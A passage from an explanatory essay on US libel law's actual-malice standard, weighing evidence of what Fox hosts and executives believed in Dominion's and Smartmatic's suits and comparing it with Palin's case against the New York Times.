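Hannity's testimony is direct evidence of what he believed, and he had no obvious reason to invent a doubt that could cost his employer a fortune. Carlson's message is also direct evidence of belief, but he shared some of his doubts with viewers the next day. Dominion's claim about his programme concerned Lindell's appearance two months later. Carlson could have been sincere by then only if he had changed his mind about Dominion, which is possible but not very likely.

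The evidence about Bartiromo concerns what she had seen. Powell's source was so plainly unreliable that most people would have started to doubt Powell too, but Bartiromo may not have. Dominion's filing, which Decoding Fox News (2026) quotes in *A Timeline of Maria Bartiromo*, complained that she had posted unfounded allegations of "vote dumps" on social media on 5 November. Someone who already expected fraud might have believed Powell regardless of her sources.

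It also matters exactly what somebody disbelieved, because Dominion had to prove doubts about the particular statements in its suit. Michigan Public's *Fox News headed for trial, again, over 2020 election fraud claims* (2025) says internal messages showed that people from junior producers to the Murdochs knew Biden had won fairly. Someone who knew that would probably have doubted that Dominion rigged the election, but might still have thought that its machines were badly designed or that it had bribed an official somewhere.

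The messages also show what the hosts wanted. In November 2020, when a Fox reporter publicly corrected a Trump claim about Dominion, Carlson asked Hannity and Ingraham to get her fired and complained that Fox's share price was down. According to Michigan Public, the network allowed guests to spread the lies to win back Trump's supporters. That motive is a plausible reason for a network to broadcast claims it doubted, but it doesn't prove that Fox doubted them, since a network that believed the claims would have wanted those viewers just as much.

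### Why the court decided falsity and left belief to a jury

On 31 March 2023, Judge Eric Davis of the Delaware Superior Court ruled before trial that the statements about Dominion were false, and wrote that this was "CRYSTAL clear", as Fortune (2023) reported. A judge can decide a question before trial if no reasonable jury could answer it differently. Davis left actual malice for trial because neither side had shown that it should win on that question without one.

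Falsity and actual malice called for different evidence. Whether Dominion's machines had switched votes depended on facts about the machines and the count, regardless of who was speaking. Actual malice had to be decided separately for each statement and whoever was responsible for it. That person might be the host who asked the question, the producer who booked Powell or an executive who could have kept her off the air. Dominion argued that people all the way up the chain of command knew the claims were false, while Fox argued that an executive's private doubts were irrelevant unless that executive had a part in the broadcast. Davis left the jury to decide who was responsible and what they had believed.

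Suppose a juror was 95% sure that an executive had thought Powell's claims false, but only 60% sure that the executive was responsible for a particular interview. If the two judgments are independent, the probability that both are true is 57%. A message showing that its writer disbelieved the claims therefore proved much less if the writer had nothing to do with the programme.

Fox could be liable even for claims its guests had made. Quoting someone doesn't commit a reporter to agreeing with them, but American libel law generally treats someone who repeats a damaging falsehood as having published it. This is why St. Amant was wrong to think that quoting protected him. A host could publish Powell's claim without expressing any view of it, and a court would still have to decide whether the host doubted it.

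No jury answered that question, because Fox settled for $787.5 million on the eve of the trial, with Murdoch due to testify, according to Michigan Public (2025). Fox acknowledged the court's finding that certain claims about Dominion were false, but admitted no error. The payment was 49% of what Dominion had demanded, but that share doesn't measure the probability that the hosts had lied. Fox was also paying to avoid weeks of embarrassing testimony, and the jury might have awarded far less than $1.6 billion even if it found actual malice. The settlement is some evidence that Fox's lawyers, who had seen the messages in full, expected to lose.

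### Smartmatic's suit in 2026

Smartmatic, another election technology company, sued Fox for $2.7 billion in February 2021 over similar claims. At a hearing in December 2025, both sides asked Justice David Cohen of the New York State Supreme Court to decide important points without a trial. Smartmatic's lawyer told him there was no real dispute about whether Fox had acted with reckless disregard for the truth. Cohen had already rejected an attempt to use the Dominion ruling against Fox. Adweek quotes him as explaining that actual malice had not been decided in that case and that Smartmatic would have to prove it too.

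In May 2026 a New York appeals court allowed Fox to gather more evidence about a federal criminal case against Smartmatic (Washington Examiner, *Fox News granted additional discovery in Smartmatic voting machine case*, 2026). Smartmatic has called the prosecution part of a "campaign of retribution" by the Trump administration. Fox hopes to show that the company's business was in trouble before the broadcasts (Mediaite, *Court Grants Fox News Additional Discovery in Smartmatic Case*). That would affect how much Smartmatic had lost, not what anyone at Fox believed. The suit was still pending on 4 September 2026, according to Decoding Fox News, which also reported that Fox had dismissed Bartiromo the day before.

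### What the published words contributed

In Palin's suit, much of the evidence came from the text. The editorial established what the accusation was, and a comparison with Williamson's draft showed that Bennet had added it. The surviving hyperlink was a clue to what he hadn't read. But a reader who had only the editorial, and knew the facts of the Arizona shooting, could easily have concluded that its writer was lying, because the sentences were confident and false, and the paper's own archive contradicted them. Bennet's emails made an honest mistake more likely than that reader would have thought.

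In Dominion's suit, private messages moved the inference in the opposite direction. Viewers could hear which hosts challenged Powell and which encouraged her, but a host who believed her could ask the same questions as one who was humouring the audience, and then the interview is no evidence either way. The claims were so far-fetched that, under St. Amant, a jury could have counted their improbability as evidence of doubt. But millions of Americans believed them, so improbability alone was a poor way to tell whether a host believed them too.

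Johnson (2026), in *Lawsuit against Ex-Overstock CEO tied to 2020 election film falls apart*, reports that a former Dominion executive later lost his suit against Patrick Byrne, who had financed the election film "The Deep Rig". The suit failed on the issue of actual malice. Under the rule in Sullivan, two people can make the same false accusation and only the one who doubted it is liable.

### What a verdict can establish

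Both juries unanimously found the Times not liable, but they could have done so without thinking that Bennet believed what he wrote, because both required Palin to prove her case by clear and convincing evidence. If that standard means 75%, every juror could have thought it 70% likely that he had serious doubts and still have voted for the Times. The speed of the second verdict makes this unlikely, but it could also mean that the jurors quickly agreed that Palin hadn't proved enough.

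The first verdict may not have been about Bennet's belief, because the jurors were wrongly told that Palin had to prove what he meant readers to understand. They could have decided that he knew the link was false but hadn't meant to blame her, and still reached the same verdict. They also hadn't seen the articles from The Atlantic's website. A historian would have read those articles and anything else that might show what Bennet knew, and could have reported a probability without deciding who won.

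A verdict against Fox would have been more informative, because it would have required the jury to find clear and convincing evidence that someone responsible knew the claims were false or had serious doubts about them. But the jury would not have had to decide which, because the law makes a host who is certain that a guest is lying liable on the same terms as one who has serious doubts and puts her on air anyway.
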